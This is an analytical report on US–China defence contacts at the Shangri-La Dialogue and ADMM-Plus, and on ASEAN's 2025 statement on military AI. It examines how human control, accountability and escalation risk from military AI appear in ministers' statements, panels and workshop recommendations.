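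Li Shangfu replaced Wei in March 2023. In early May, the Pentagon invited Li to meet Austin at that year's Dialogue, and China refused a few days before the event opened, according to CBS News' *China declines invitation to meet with U.S. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin*. The obvious obstacle was the US sanctions imposed on Li in 2018 over the purchase of Russian fighter jets, according to Al Jazeera's *China declines meeting between defence chiefs with US*. In the American view, the sanctions did not prevent Austin from doing official business with Li. A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman replied that Washington knew why military communication was difficult, according to TRT World's *China defence chief Li turns down meeting with US counterpart* (2023).

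The sanctions gave Beijing an understandable reason not to let its minister meet the government that had imposed them on him, but they can't be the whole explanation. China had already refused a call about the balloon in February, when the minister was still Wei, whom Washington had not sanctioned.

Austin and Li shook hands and spoke briefly at the opening dinner. The U.S. Air Force's *Austin Underscores Importance of Partnerships in Securing a Shared Vision for Indo-Pacific* quotes the Pentagon's spokesman, who said the pair "did not have a substantive exchange". On 3 June, while both ministers were in Singapore, a Chinese destroyer crossed about 150 yards in front of the USS Chung-Hoon in the Taiwan Strait. Officers would normally have reviewed such an encounter in the maritime talks that China had suspended.

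The 2023 Dialogue is the best test of whether this forum can substitute for suspended bilateral talks. Regular US–China defence talks had stopped, both defence ministers attended, and Austin wanted to meet. He was able to complain publicly that China was unwilling to improve crisis management, but the forum could not secure a meeting with his Chinese counterpart.

By the time Austin met Dong Jun on 31 May 2024, the two governments had already restored most of their military contacts. Global Times' *Chinese, US defense chiefs hold first in-person meeting since 2022* (2024) lists those that had resumed after the Woodside summit, including video calls between the ministers in April and between senior defence officials in May. The newspaper, which the Communist Party controls, says these contacts "paved the way" for the meeting in Singapore. The thaw therefore made the sideline meeting possible,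 and the forum provided the venue.

The meeting was still useful. According to the Pentagon's *Readout of Secretary of Defense Lloyd J. Austin III's Meeting*, Austin reaffirmed that theatre commanders would resume telephone calls "in the coming months" and welcomed plans for a working group on crisis communications by the end of the year. The Chinese spokesman, Wu Qian, was more guarded about the calls, telling reporters only that the departments concerned would keep consulting. But Admiral Samuel Paparo, the US commander in the Indo-Pacific, spoke to General Wu Yanan of China's Southern Theatre Command on 9 September, and officials held another round of policy talks that month. The Pentagon described those talks as following the ministers' meeting in Singapore. The presidents had promised the calls six months before that meeting, so the ministers were probably helping to carry out an earlier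 decision.

The silence on AI is more striking in 2024 than in 2022, because American and Chinese civilians had met in Geneva to discuss AI only seventeen days earlier. Austin's and Dong's defence ministries had not led those delegations. The two ministers met for 75 minutes, slightly longer than planned. According to the two readouts, they discussed Taiwan, the South China Sea, Ukraine, Gaza, North Korea and the mechanics of military contact, though not every topic appears in both. In *Bottom line stressed at Sino-US defense talks*, Jiang (2024) quotes Wu Qian as saying that it is "better to talk than not to talk". Readouts are incomplete, so one of the ministers may have raised AI in passing, but at least one government would probably have announced any agreement on it.

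Dong did not attend in 2025. The Tribune's *China reduces its footprint at Shangri-La Dialogue* (2026) names Hu Gangfeng as head of that year's delegation. The new US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called China a direct threat in his speech, and Beijing accused him of vilifying it, according to Nukta's *'Where is China' ask delegates at Asian defense forum* (2026), which draws on Reuters reporting.

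### The 2026 panel on strategic stability

The IISS had already added a special session on AI and cyberwarfare to the Dialogue in 2018, according to Shephard Media's *US needs to become proactive on AI and cyber threats*. When the Dialogue met on 29 May 2026, it drew 54 ministerial-level delegates, according to de Souza (2026) in the Singapore armed forces' magazine. Mothership's *No more 'freeloading', China's delegation, war in an AI age* (2026) reports that AI was on participants' minds in almost every session, including the opening speech by Vietnam's president, To Lam.

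The discussion closest to the subject of US–China talks took place on Saturday 30 May, in a special session called "Managing Threats to Strategic Stability". Strategic stability usually means that no nuclear-armed state has a strong reason to strike first. The speakers kept returning to AI, although the organisers had not billed the session as being about it.

Meng Xiangqing said the United States and Israel had used AI to select more than a thousand targets in the first days of the war with Iran. Meng accepted that this might make armed forces more effective but warned that it could also put a war beyond anyone's control. According to The Next Web's *AI eclipsed nuclear weapons as the dominant threat*, the Pentagon has confirmed part of this account, acknowledging that its forces used "advanced AI tools" to sift data and reach targeting decisions faster, in a campaign that had hit more than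 13,000 targets.

Meng's account differs from the Pentagon's in an important way. The human contribution may be very small if software selects a target and an officer signs it off, but it could be large if software sifts intelligence and an officer selects the target. A rule on human control over targeting would have to specify which of these it allows. An American officer on the panel could have explained to the international audience where US practice falls, and corrected or defended the Chinese general's claim about it. But no American appears among the panellists named by Bloomberg or Mothership.

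Lieutenant General Nauman Zakria, who commands Pakistan's Army Rocket Force, warned that AI could over-shorten the "OODA loop", military shorthand for the cycle in which a commander observes, orients, decides and acts. When that happens, "a human can't evaluate the situation fast enough", Zakria said, as quoted in Bloomberg's *At summit, AI dangers dwarf nuclear concerns* (2026). "People will act irrationally, and the actions will be extreme." Zakria was speaking a year after Pakistan fought India, both nuclear-armed states.

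Meng feared that algorithms would take decisions away from people, whereas in Zakria's scenario people still make the decisions but make them badly because they have no time. This difference affects what governments should negotiate, because a pledge of human control addresses Meng's fear but does almost nothing about Zakria's. Officers in Zakria's scenario would gain more from a measure that gives them more time, such as an agreement to telephone before retaliating for the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

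General Onno Eichelsheim, the Dutch chief of defence, agreed that AI created a huge risk of escalation, but added, "I'm not naive. It'll be used in the domain." He pointed to Ukraine, whose forces use AI to anticipate Russian attacks. This is a fair objection to trying to keep AI out of war altogether, but it leaves room for rules about particular uses and makes them more urgent.

Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, was the only panellist from outside defence and security. "We don't know where the trigger is pulled," she said. The person responsible for a strike might be thousands of kilometres away. This is an operational problem for the Red Cross, whose staff protect themselves and civilians by contacting whoever controls the weapons. Spoljaric said such coordination had become harder than ever. A Chinese or American duty officer trying to report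 a malfunction would face the same difficulty. A hotline helps only if the person who answers can quickly identify and reach the unit running the system.

### China's call for rules

*Major powers urged to guard strategic stability* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Meng also warned against a "rules vacuum" in the military use of new technologies and said that letting algorithms decide matters of life and death could well lead to a loss of control. Meng said people must always keep "control over war and related weapon systems". China had submitted a position paper on military AI under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and supported a legally binding agreement "when conditions are ripe".

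On its face, Meng's formula goes well beyond anything the two governments have agreed, because it covers war as a whole, while the Lima sentence of 2024 covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the formula does not specify any decision that a person must make. A commander could order an operation, leave every later choice to software, and still claim to have kept control over the war.

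The condition on the binding agreement is just as loose, because Meng gave no test for when conditions would be ripe. The Next Web notes that China's position paper contains no proposal to restrict lethal autonomous weapons and that its armed forces are investing heavily in AI. China can therefore support a treaty in principle without slowing any of its programmes. This fits Zhang Qiaochu's view at the Singapore workshop that Beijing prefers flexible arrangements to legal limits. It also explains how an officer from a military that dislikes arms control could call for a treaty.

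I would not be quite right to dismiss the statement as propaganda, though.

Meng spoke as head of a delegation that China's top military body had approved, and the words are on record. An American negotiator could quote them and ask which weapon systems they cover.

Meng paired the remarks on AI with a proposal that the five recognised nuclear-weapon states negotiate a treaty not to use nuclear weapons first against one another. The United States has never adopted a no-first-use policy. If China ties the two subjects together in official talks, an agreement on military AI may have to wait until the two countries settle the harder question of no first use.

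The Dialogue ended without any agreement on military AI. Because the meeting issues no communiqué, this is a weak criticism, but governments can still announce initiatives there. Seventeen countries, not including the United States or China, announced voluntary principles on protecting seabed infrastructure that same weekend.

### Hegseth's speech and one question

Hegseth addressed the full conference on the same Saturday. The official text, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at the 2026 Shangri-La Dialogue* (Hegseth, 2026), does not contain the word "AI". Mothership called the omission "somewhat ironic", given how much everyone else said about AI. Hegseth spoke mainly about money, and told allies to spend 3.5% of national income on defence.

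The omission of military AI from the speech doesn't show that the Pentagon was uninterested in it. That weekend Hegseth joined the British and Australian defence ministers in announcing a project to develop uncrewed undersea vehicles. His speech also left out Taiwan. Xiao and Heijmans (2026), in *Hegseth seeks to convince allies U.S. should stay quiet on Taiwan*, point out that no Pentagon chief had done that at Shangri-La for more than a decade. Hegseth evidently wanted to avoid irritating China two weeks after the Beijing summit, but he may have left out military AI simply because it didn't fit a speech about burden-sharing.

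Hegseth said that American officers were meeting their Chinese counterparts more often and that open lines between the two militaries could "reduce the risk of miscalculation", and he called this dialogue "a practical guardrail". The same argument could easily extend from ships and aircraft to the software that steers them, but Hegseth did not make that connection.

A member of the Chinese delegation then asked how Washington would carry out the two presidents' agreement to build a "constructive China-US relationship of strategic stability", according to China's state broadcaster, CGTN (2026). In a China Daily report carried by Capital FM, Hegseth called the idea "real, substantive and meaningful for the history of peace", praised the leaders' framing and spoke of mutual respect. The reported answer includes no meeting, date or measure for carrying out the agreement.

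The question did not mention AI either. Chinese delegates had the chance to question the head of the Pentagon on the day a Chinese general accused US forces of letting AI select targets, and they invited him to endorse a phrase that Beijing likes. They were pleased with the result. Da Wei, who directs the Tsinghua centre, found Hegseth's use of the phrase "commendable", though he was wary of Hegseth's talk of carrying a big stick. The two countries' representatives spoke at the same conference on the same day without addressing each other on military AI.

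### Why Dong Jun stayed away

Chinese defence ministers have attended the Shangri-La Dialogue less often than recent coverage suggests. China has sent delegations since 2007, but by Nukta's account its minister came only in 2011, in 2019 and from 2022 to 2024, or to five of the 23 Dialogues. An academic officer also led the delegation in 2017 and 2018. Still, Dong attended in 2024, so his absence in the next two years was a choice, and Beijing has not explained it convincingly in public.

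Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, thought that China was "trying to avoid tough questions". Some would have been about Taiwan and others about corruption purges in the armed forces. The purges had reached two former defence ministers, Wei and Li, who represented China in 2022 and 2023. Both have since received suspended death sentences, according to The Tribune. An audience in Singapore would have asked Dong what this meant for the army's readiness. But Dong attended in 2024, seven months after Li's dismissal, when he faced the same two subjects.

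That visit may have put Beijing off. Hou Yichao, who covered the 2026 Dialogue for the Chinese outlet Phoenix New Media, writes in a commentary for RSIS, the Singapore research school where Benjamin Ho works, that Dong answered questions after his 2024 speech with a long statement on Taiwan. The IISS's director-general, Bastian Giegerich, interrupted him several times from the chair. Hou thinks the footage, which spread on Chinese social media, strengthened a belief in China's defence establishment that the forum is unfriendly. Ho traces the distrust further back, to a Chinese view that the Dialogue exists to promote Western opinions, and notes that China prefers its own Xiangshan Forum in Beijing, where it sets the agenda.

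Hou also offers explanations specific to each year. In 2025, Beijing considered Hegseth discourteous and wanted to observe him before agreeing to a formal meeting. In 2026, the Trump–Xi summit had just gone well, and a minister speaking publicly would have had to repeat China's positions on Taiwan and risk a quarrel. Washington had also not decided on a large arms sale to Taiwan, and Dong was unlikely to prevent it by going to Singapore. The analysts cited in AFP's *Pentagon chief hits measured tone on China at Asia defence meet* (2026) attribute the absence to confidence, since an established power feels less need to justify itself in public.

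These explanations are hard to separate. Dong had met Hegseth in Beijing earlier that month, so a wish to avoid him does not explain the 2026 absence. Distrust of the IISS would explain both absences. So would the purges, because a minister whose two predecessors ended up in prison has good reason to avoid unscripted appearances abroad, but outsiders can't check this. The simplest reading is that a visit risked embarrassment and offered Beijing little it could not get directly from Washington.

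None of these explanations involves AI, so a better AI agenda wouldn't bring the minister back. A format without public questions might have a slightly better chance.

Singapore's defence minister, Chan Chun Sing, objected when journalists called the Chinese delegation "low-level". He had a point, since Chinese speakers sat on two of the three special-session panels and asked questions throughout the weekend, and the delegation included Cui Tiankai, China's ambassador in Washington from 2013 to 2021. As the host, Chan also had an interest in not offending the delegation, because Singapore would like China's defence minister to attend again. Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese colonel and member of the delegation, admitted that its level was "relatively low this time". Both men can be right, because the delegates were well informed but had no authority to make decisions.

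Bilahari Kausikan, a retired Singaporean diplomat, thought the Dialogue's main purpose was to bring the US defence secretary to South-East Asia at least once a year, and that a Chinese minister would be "nice but not essential". If he is right, the Dialogue can thrive for years without hosting US–China talks.

### "Less Shangri-La"

American commitment to the forum is not guaranteed either. Hegseth told the delegates, "We don't need more conferences. We need more combat power," and then asked for "less Shangri-La, more ships, more subs". The defence ministers of two friendly countries pushed back. New Zealand's Chris Penk saw no need to choose between ships and Shangri-La, and Australia's Richard Marles argued that smaller states have influence only "when the rules apply".

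Hegseth's remark was a rebuke to allies who talk about defence without paying for it, not a criticism of talks with China. He also told the conference that he wished his Chinese counterpart were there, and that he looked forward to other occasions to discuss actions "at sea or in the air" that the two sides perceive differently. So he seems to value contact with the Chinese military and to care little where it happens. That is awkward for the Dialogue, because a US defence secretary doesn't need it if he can meet Dong in Beijing, and if he can't, Dong is unlikely to be in Singapore either.

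The Dialogue's sponsors pose a smaller problem. Mothership reports that Helsing, a German military AI company, sponsored the event in 2026, and that the American company Palantir did so in 2024 and 2025. Palantir makes software that helps US forces find and rank targets, and Helsing makes attack drones. Any serious rule on human control over targeting would affect both companies.

There is no sign that either company influenced the choice of speakers, and the 2026 panel did little to promote their products. Their engineers might improve a technical discussion, because they know what the software can do. But Chinese officials who already consider the Dialogue a Western platform will notice that a supplier to the Pentagon helped to pay for it. If the IISS wanted to host a US–China exchange on military AI, it would be sensible to fund that session from other sources.

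### What a minister and a scholar can settle

RSIS (2026) argued in July that security conferences were becoming "invaluable for risk reduction and norm formation". The record in Singapore gives some support to the claim about norm formation. Meng and Eichelsheim disagreed about a good deal, but both treated escalation through AI as a real danger in front of officers from dozens of countries. Governments find it harder to deny the problem if such statements are repeated often enough.

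In an exchange with a US minister, a Chinese scholar can also ask a question that an official would need permission to ask. The answer will reach China's military leadership, since Hou reports that the Central Military Commission decides on the delegation. Scholars can also propose ideas that Beijing can disown. If Meng had suggested that the two navies tell each other when they lose control of a drone, Hegseth could have shown interest without committing either government.

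Reducing risk between two armed forces also requires officials on both sides to agree which incidents justify a call, who answers it and what the caller must disclose, and then to order their officers to comply. Hegseth could give such an order to American forces with the president's approval, but nobody in the Chinese delegation could give one to Chinese forces, and Hegseth had no way to tell which of Meng's statements were policy and which were personal opinion. For reasons of protocol, a defence secretary is also unlikely to negotiate at length with a professor, however well informed.

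Dong's presence would not have solved all of these problems. Unlike Wei and Li, he did not receive a seat on the Central Military Commission after becoming minister, so he too would have needed instructions from above. When the two countries' defence ministers did meet, they talked about Taiwan. If China sent Dong back to Singapore, the ministers could again meet on the sidelines, but they would discuss AI only if officials had prepared the subject beforehand.

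The IISS's annual "Sherpa Meeting" might suit the preparation better than the main Dialogue. Senior defence officials and academics gather for it each January at the same hotel, ahead of the Dialogue. The 2026 meeting ran from 18 to 20 January, according to MINDEF's *Chan Chun Sing* (2026). A mid-ranking American official and a Chinese officer-scholar could meet there without either government losing face, and discuss what counts as an AI incident at sea. Ho likewise suggests that smaller forums may suit sensitive topics better than the Dialogue does. But the two defence ministries would first have to instruct their participants to discuss military AI.

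## The ASEAN defence ministers' 2025 statement on AI

At an ADMM retreat in Penang, Malaysia, on 26 February 2025, ASEAN's defence ministers issued a joint statement asking officials to take up military AI, including in the ADMM-Plus working groups that American and Chinese officers can attend. The statement appears to be the first ADMM text devoted to AI. ASEAN's official list, *ADMM Joint Declarations*, has ten earlier texts dated between February 2018 and March 2024, none with a title about AI.

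The statement is useful for US–China talks mainly because an ASEAN official can cite it to justify proposing AI for a working group's agenda. It places no specific limit on what any armed force may do, and the United States and China are not parties to it.

### Thirteen clauses and four commitments

The full text (ASEAN, 2025) is three pages long. The first thirteen clauses are a preamble listing what the ministers took into account, and the commitments come at the end.

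The ministers approach AI through "non-traditional security challenges", the diplomatic term for dangers other than foreign armies, such as disasters, piracy and terrorism. They welcome ASEAN's civilian guide to AI ethics and its working group on AI governance, but only note a December 2024 UN resolution on AI in the military domain. In diplomatic usage, "note" acknowledges that a text exists without expressing the approval that "welcome" does.

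In the seventh clause, the ministers come closest to the dangers that would concern Washington and Beijing. They say AI brings greater precision and accuracy, but list an arms race, miscalculation, overdependence and a lower threshold for conflict among its risks. These are mostly dangers between states, so the ministers' concerns went beyond natural disasters and piracy. They then ask for further assessment of AI's effects on international stability, praise AI as a catalyst for innovation, and note that their own armed forces are already adopting it.

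They then commit themselves to four things:

1. to promote "accountable and responsible use" of AI in defence, consistent with international law;
2. to promote cooperation that improves ASEAN's defence technology and narrows the gaps between members, for example through training, joint research and technology transfer;
3. to develop cooperation on AI through existing bodies, namely the ASEAN Cyber Defence Network, the ADMM's cybersecurity centre and the ADMM-Plus working group on cyber security;
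4. to encourage all the ADMM-Plus experts' working groups to bring AI into their work "where appropriate".

None of the statement's commitments requires a government to refrain from anything or to notify anyone. Their main verbs are "promote", "develop" and "encourage", and a defence ministry could meet most of the commitments by holding a seminar. The second and third commitments are mainly about acquiring more knowledge and capability.

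| Subject | In the preamble | In the commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | A need for safeguards, some of them concerning "human judgement and control" when force is used | None, but accountability and responsibility can "never be transferred to machines" |
| International law | Members' "respective obligations" | International law, including the law of armed conflict |
| Nuclear weapons | None, apart from a reference to non-proliferation and disarmament efforts | None |
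| Autonomous weapons | None | None |
| Outside partners | Praise for past cooperation, and a wish to exchange information | Work through the ADMM-Plus working groups |
| Notification or hotlines | None | None |

The language on human control covers the use of force in general, so it is broader than the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons, but it is also much weaker. The ministers recognise a need for measures that "relate to" human control, but they do not specify any decision that a person must make. The phrase "respective obligations" does not create a common standard, because ASEAN's members have not all ratified the same treaties on the conduct of war.

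The sentence on accountability is stronger, but a drafting error makes it ambiguous. The ministers commit to "promote" responsible use "and ensuring" that responsibility never passes to machines, which leaves it unclear whether they must ensure this or only promote it. Accountability also differs from control, since a commander can be accountable for a drone that nobody was controlling when it fired.

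The omission of autonomous weapons is odd, because governments have debated them at the UN for more than a decade. The omission of nuclear weapons is easier to explain, since no ASEAN member has any and a 1995 treaty already bans them from the region. The ministers also did not define AI, set a deadline or budget, or make any official responsible for reporting progress. The statement is a political promise by ten governments, excluding Timor-Leste, which joined ASEAN eight months later.

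### Reading more into the text

Some commentators in the region read more into the statement than the ministers wrote. *On ASEAN cooperation in the field of Artificial Intelligence in defence sector* (2025), by Nguyen Khanh and Huy San in the Vietnamese military's *National Defence Journal*, calls it an "important legal framework", though it creates no legal duty. The article means a framework for armed forces to cooperate in researching, developing and using AI, so it treats the statement chiefly as permission to go ahead. The article's summary also lists the clause on human judgement alongside the commitments, as if it had the same standing.

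Their list of dangers is more specific than the ministers'. They warn that autonomous weapons might identify and attack targets without human authorisation, and that leaders who expect few casualties may come to see war as an acceptable way to settle disputes. They also expect AI to help with early warning and with simulating "grey zone" scenarios, meaning coercion short of open war. Vietnam has good reason to want such simulations, given its dispute with China in the South China Sea.

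Siti Nurnabilah Haji Abd Rahman, a researcher at Brunei's defence institute, found transparency and "human-in-the-loop" oversight in the statement, although neither term appears in it. This kind of misreading is harmless in an article or a talk, but it would matter in a working group, where two officers could both cite the statement while disagreeing about whether a person has to approve each strike.

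### What members want from military AI

Siti Nurnabilah was speaking at a workshop on AI in defence that the Network of ASEAN Defence and Security Institutions (NADI) held in Pattaya, Thailand, from 26 to 29 August 2025. NADI is a Track II body made up of military institutes and think tanks. Nine countries took part. The list of participants in NADI's *Chairman's Report of Track II Network of ASEAN Defence and Security Institutions* (2025) does not include Cambodia, which had fought a border conflict with Thailand the month before.

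The speakers agreed that AI was useful and dangerous, but they wanted it for different purposes. Captain James Ramon of the Philippine armed forces wanted better surveillance of contested waters, and proposed drawing on NATO standards. Thailand's Colonel Piyaphan Phanwiroj was more concerned with smugglers, traffickers and insurgents on land borders. Vietnam's Senior Colonel Vu Cao Dinh preferred to begin with "less sensitive fields", such as disasters and other non-traditional threats. A shared rule on targeting software would therefore have affected some members' plans much more than others'.

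Their capabilities differ just as widely. Singapore has contracted the American company Oracle to supply an isolated cloud and AI service for its defence technology agency, according to Modern Diplomacy's *From Malacca to the Sulu Sea, AI is rewriting maritime security*. Stratsea's *Security by Algorithm?* (2026) describes Malaysia as treating AI largely as a matter of economic growth and public services, with defence uses expanding slowly. In a speech reported in The Vibes' *AI Vulnerabilities* (2025), Malaysia's deputy defence minister approached AI as a cyber defence problem. At the workshop, Brigadier General Win Bo of Myanmar acknowledged that some members lack the infrastructure and money to keep up.

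Training and technology transfer appeal to the members that are behind in AI, and the members that are ahead lose little by offering them. The burden of a detailed restriction would be harder to spread evenly. Singapore might soon have to change how it tests a system, while Laos could accept the same restriction and change almost nothing.

ASEAN members also buy their weapons from different countries. Singapore has ordered American F-35 fighters, Vietnam flies Russian-built Sukhois, and Thailand has ordered a Chinese submarine. Manufacturers guard the software and data inside such weapons, so even if ASEAN's members agreed on one testing procedure, they could not easily apply it to all of these weapons. The ministers promised technology transfer only "on mutually agreed terms", so a supplier can refuse. Speakers from Brunei and from Indonesia's defence university wanted joint research partly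 to reduce dependence on outsiders. Win Bo, by contrast, suggested seeking help from the United States, China, Japan and the European Union.

The members were also reluctant to take sides. Later that year, Malaysia's defence minister, Mohamed Khaled Nordin, took the usual approach of praising each power. He called the United States "a proponent of security", China "a critical promoter of global prosperity" and India "a powerhouse of ideas and discoveries", according to Malay Mail (2025). ASEAN planned naval exercises with all three. The Penang statement names no outside power. Washington might have taken an objection to AI-assisted targeting as criticism, and a warning about drones near disputed reefs could have annoyed Beijing.

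In *Harnessing Emerging Technologies in Defence*, Muhammad Faizal Bin Abdul Rahman (2025), a research fellow at RSIS in Singapore, regards unity as part of the statement's purpose. He argues that competition between the major powers is dividing ASEAN's members, and that they are more likely to stay united if the organisation is useful to them. On this view, the ministers' emphasis on sharing the benefits of AI helps keep them united. Some of the uses of AI he suggests are modest, such as a chatbot for the ADMM website. His argument explains why the ministers might reasonably have preferred a vague text that all ten could support to a precise one that divided them, but it also gives them little reason to make the text more precise later.

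### How the workshop dropped "binding"

Several speakers in Pattaya wanted to go much further than the ministers. Brigadier General Tarsisius Yoga Pranoto of Indonesia proposed a permanent ASEAN working group on AI in defence, which would draft regulations and ethical standards. First Admiral Ruby Alamsyah, from Indonesia's defence university, wanted a binding code of conduct with limits on operations. The Malaysian Institute of Defence and Security favoured common guidelines first and binding regional policies later.

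Others preferred to use what ASEAN already had. Adam Leong Kok Wey of Malaysia's National Defence University argued that a new body would duplicate the Cyber Defence Network, and wanted that network to coordinate offensive as well as defensive operations. It seems unlikely that all eleven current members would agree on joint offensive operations of any kind.

The participants settled on five recommendations:

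- a code of responsible military AI, together with a code of practice for defence;
- a regional centre for sharing intelligence on AI threats, with AI added to existing cyber bodies;
- more cooperation with companies, outside partners and ASEAN's civilian AI officials;
- more use of AI in ADMM-Plus projects, defence education and confidence-building measures;
- a long-term roadmap for research, training and regulation.

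None of the five includes the word "binding" or the permanent working group. The officers and scholars at the unofficial meeting in Pattaya had no power to commit their governments, yet they still settled on voluntary measures. A binding rule that could not survive there would have even less chance among ministers, and less still once eight outside powers joined them.

The code is still worth having because it could turn "human judgement and control" into a list of decisions, even if each government remained free to ignore it. The workshop's chairman was to send the report to the ministers through their senior officials, two months before the next ADMM.

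### Kuala Lumpur adopts nothing new on AI

That October, before the meetings in Kuala Lumpur, Khaled told reporters that the ministers would "also adopt" a joint statement on AI cooperation in defence, according to The Star's *ADMM adopts Asean observer team, disaster protocol and AI defence statement*. Readers could reasonably conclude that a second text was coming, or that the ministers had never formally adopted the first.

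Neither was true. In the declaration ASEAN (2025) issued from Kuala Lumpur on 31 October, the ministers welcomed the AI statement "adopted by the ADMM Retreat on 26 February 2025". Khaled's title for the supposedly new text is almost identical to that of the Penang statement. The ministers did adopt a joint statement in Kuala Lumpur, but it concerned a plan for political and security cooperation, as MINDEF's *ASEAN Defence Ministers Reaffirm Commitment to Regional Peace* (2025) confirms. Khaled also spoke of 25 initiatives, "a record for a single year", so he was probably listing everything Malaysia had achieved as chair, including the February text.

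In the Kuala Lumpur declaration, the ministers summarised their own statement as promoting "collaboration to enhance collective defence capabilities in AI" and as evidence of the ADMM's active role on non-traditional security. They left out human judgement, international law and accountability. Their choice suggests that they valued the statement more as a programme for building capability than as a set of restraints, although a one-sentence summary has to omit something.

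The ministers adopted nine other documents in the same declaration, none of which was a code or roadmap for AI. The closest was a roadmap for the Cyber Defence Network, one of the bodies through which they had promised to cooperate on AI. The roadmap's stated purpose is to strengthen cyber defence, though it may well help members protect the data that military AI depends on. The ministers also commended existing hotlines and rules for military encounters as ways to avoid miscalculation, but did not connect them to AI.

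The following month, ASEAN's army chiefs linked AI to faster and more accurate disaster relief in the joint statement of the ASEAN Chiefs of Army Multilateral Meeting (ACAMM, 2025). They also looked ahead to a 2026 field exercise combining three ADMM-Plus working groups. Disaster relief is the easiest way for AI to enter ASEAN's military cooperation, because every member faces disasters and finding survivors sooner is uncontroversial.

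### The Philippines' turn

In May 2025, Abdul Rahman urged Malaysia to work with the Philippines, the next chair, to keep AI in defence on the agenda after the handover, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Asean urged to address AI threats amid South China Sea tensions* (2025). The Star's *Philippines aims to push for practical defence cooperation for Asean members* (2025) reports that the Philippine defence department later included AI among the key areas of its 2026 programme, alongside maritime security, disaster resilience and peacekeeping.

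AI had become much less visible by the time the ministers met in Cebu on 28 October 2026. The Philippine defence secretary, Gilberto Teodoro, set out three priorities: ASEAN unity, practical cooperation and candid discussion of threats. Angeles (2026), in *Stronger regional unity essential*, reports these and Teodoro's comments on the South China Sea and the Thai–Cambodian ceasefire, but does not mention AI. The ministers adopted five initiatives that day. AsiaOne's *Singapore takes over ASEAN defence meetings chairmanship from the Philippines* (2026), which covers the next day's handover, does not mention AI either.

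There is no public sign that the ministers agreed on an AI code or went beyond what they had promised in Penang twenty months earlier, although one of the five initiatives or a clause in the Cebu declaration may concern AI. The chair had named AI as a key area but apparently had no prominent result to announce. South China Sea tensions and a fragile ceasefire between two members probably left ministers little time for AI.

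### Permission without a rule

The Penang statement would make it easier to bring AI into the ADMM-Plus. ASEAN's members, who screen new initiatives first, have already agreed that the working groups should include AI where appropriate. An official who objected to discussing AI at all would be contradicting a statement their own minister had endorsed. The working groups can also add AI to an existing exercise, so the nineteen governments would not need to agree to create an eighth group.

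This helps only with ASEAN's side of the process. The eight partners did not adopt the statement, and its fourth commitment only encourages groups in which they take part as equals. In their joint statement of November 2025, the ADMM-Plus ministers promised to continue confidence-building measures on "emerging security challenges" (ADMM-Plus, 2025), a phrase that could include AI. The United States or China could still reject a particular exercise, or send an officer with instructions to say nothing.

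The statement does not bar a navy from deploying a drone boat that can open fire without an officer's approval. The navy could name an officer who is accountable for the boat, carry out a legal review, and then claim that it had done everything the ministers asked. Another government might complain that the boat lacked human control, but it could not point to a commitment that the navy had broken.

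The accountability sentence might nevertheless be worth proposing to the ADMM-Plus. Under it, if a Chinese drone struck an American ship, or the reverse, the drone's owner could say it had malfunctioned but would still be responsible for the collision. Neither government would have to give up a weapon to accept this. The sentence would add little to international law, which already makes states responsible for what their armed forces do. It would be useful because both defence ministries would explicitly apply that principle to AI before an accident gave one of them a reason to dispute it.

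Abdul Rahman (2025), in *AI in Defence*, makes more practical proposals, which he also presented in Pattaya. He first proposes that the national contacts of existing ADMM bodies pass on their analysis of AI risks to the right departments in their ministries. He also wants defence officials to meet ASEAN's working group on AI governance, which belongs to its economic side. ASEAN thus has a milder version of the split between economic and defence officials in the US–China talks.

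His most useful proposal for those talks is a maritime exercise in an ADMM-Plus working group. Participants would use AI to analyse ships' movements and predict their intentions, and practise with sea drones. The exercise could show American and Chinese officers how others react when software wrongly labels a vessel hostile. It could use a fictional program, so neither side would need to reveal a real system.

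Abdul Rahman hopes such exercises could lead to confidence-building measures, and he suggests advance notice of drone deployments near maritime borders and a regional consensus on the minimum level of human oversight. The ministers did not set such a minimum in Penang. Agreeing on one would be difficult because the participants would have to say which decisions it covered and whether the same minimum applied to a patrol drone and a missile battery.

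Advance notice depends on agreed borders. In the South China Sea, a government that notifies a rival before sending a drone into disputed waters may appear to concede the rival's claim. The United States has also long refused to accept that its warships must give notice before passing through another country's territorial sea, and it would probably resist the same demand for drones. A promise to report a drone that has lost contact with its operators would avoid much of this difficulty, since the owner would be reporting a fault rather than asking permission to sail.

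## The ADMM-Plus, from Siem Reap to Cebu

The US and Chinese defence ministers held talks at two of the five ADMM-Plus meetings from 2022 to 2026, in Siem Reap and Kuala Lumpur. China had no defence minister to send in 2023, its minister refused to meet his US counterpart in 2024, and in 2026 it sent an officer from its embassy in Manila. Neither government mentioned AI in its accounts of the two talks, and the joint statement that both accepted in 2025 doesn't mention it.

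The Siem Reap talks are still the best evidence that the Asian forums can host US–China talks, because they took place while China had suspended most regular military contact with the United States.

| Meeting | China's representative | Contact with the US defence secretary | Nearest meeting of the two presidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siem Reap, November 2022 | General Wei Fenghe, defence minister | Talks of about 90 minutes | Bali, eight days earlier |
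| Jakarta, November 2023 | A delegate below ministerial rank | No ministerial talks | Woodside, hours earlier |
| Vientiane, November 2024 | Admiral Dong Jun, defence minister | China refused a meeting | Lima, five days earlier |
| Kuala Lumpur, October–November 2025 | Admiral Dong Jun, defence minister | Talks on 31 October | South Korea, the day before |
| Cebu, October 2026 | Senior Captain Yang Lei, defence attaché in Manila | No ministerial talks | Shenzhen, three weeks later |

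As the last column shows, in four of these five years the defence ministers gathered just after their presidents had met, because ASEAN, APEC and the G20 all hold their main meetings in the same few weeks of autumn. When the ministers did talk, it is therefore hard to know whether the forum or the presidents' meeting was responsible.

### Talks during the suspension

Lloyd Austin and Wei Fenghe met in Siem Reap, Cambodia, on 22 November 2022, less than four months after China had cancelled three sets of military talks over Taiwan. According to the Pentagon, Austin complained of dangerous flying by Chinese pilots and asked for serious discussion of strategic risk, crisis communication and safety at sea and in the air. The Chinese defence ministry's spokesman, Tan Kefei, blamed Washington for the state of relations and said Wei had called Taiwan a red line. But Tan also said the ministers had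 agreed that their armed forces should stay in contact and manage crises better.

Very little followed from the meeting. The ministers had agreed on the need for crisis communication, but ten weeks later, when a US fighter shot down the Chinese balloon, Beijing refused Austin's call. None of the three cancelled sets of talks resumed until after the Woodside summit, a year after Siem Reap.

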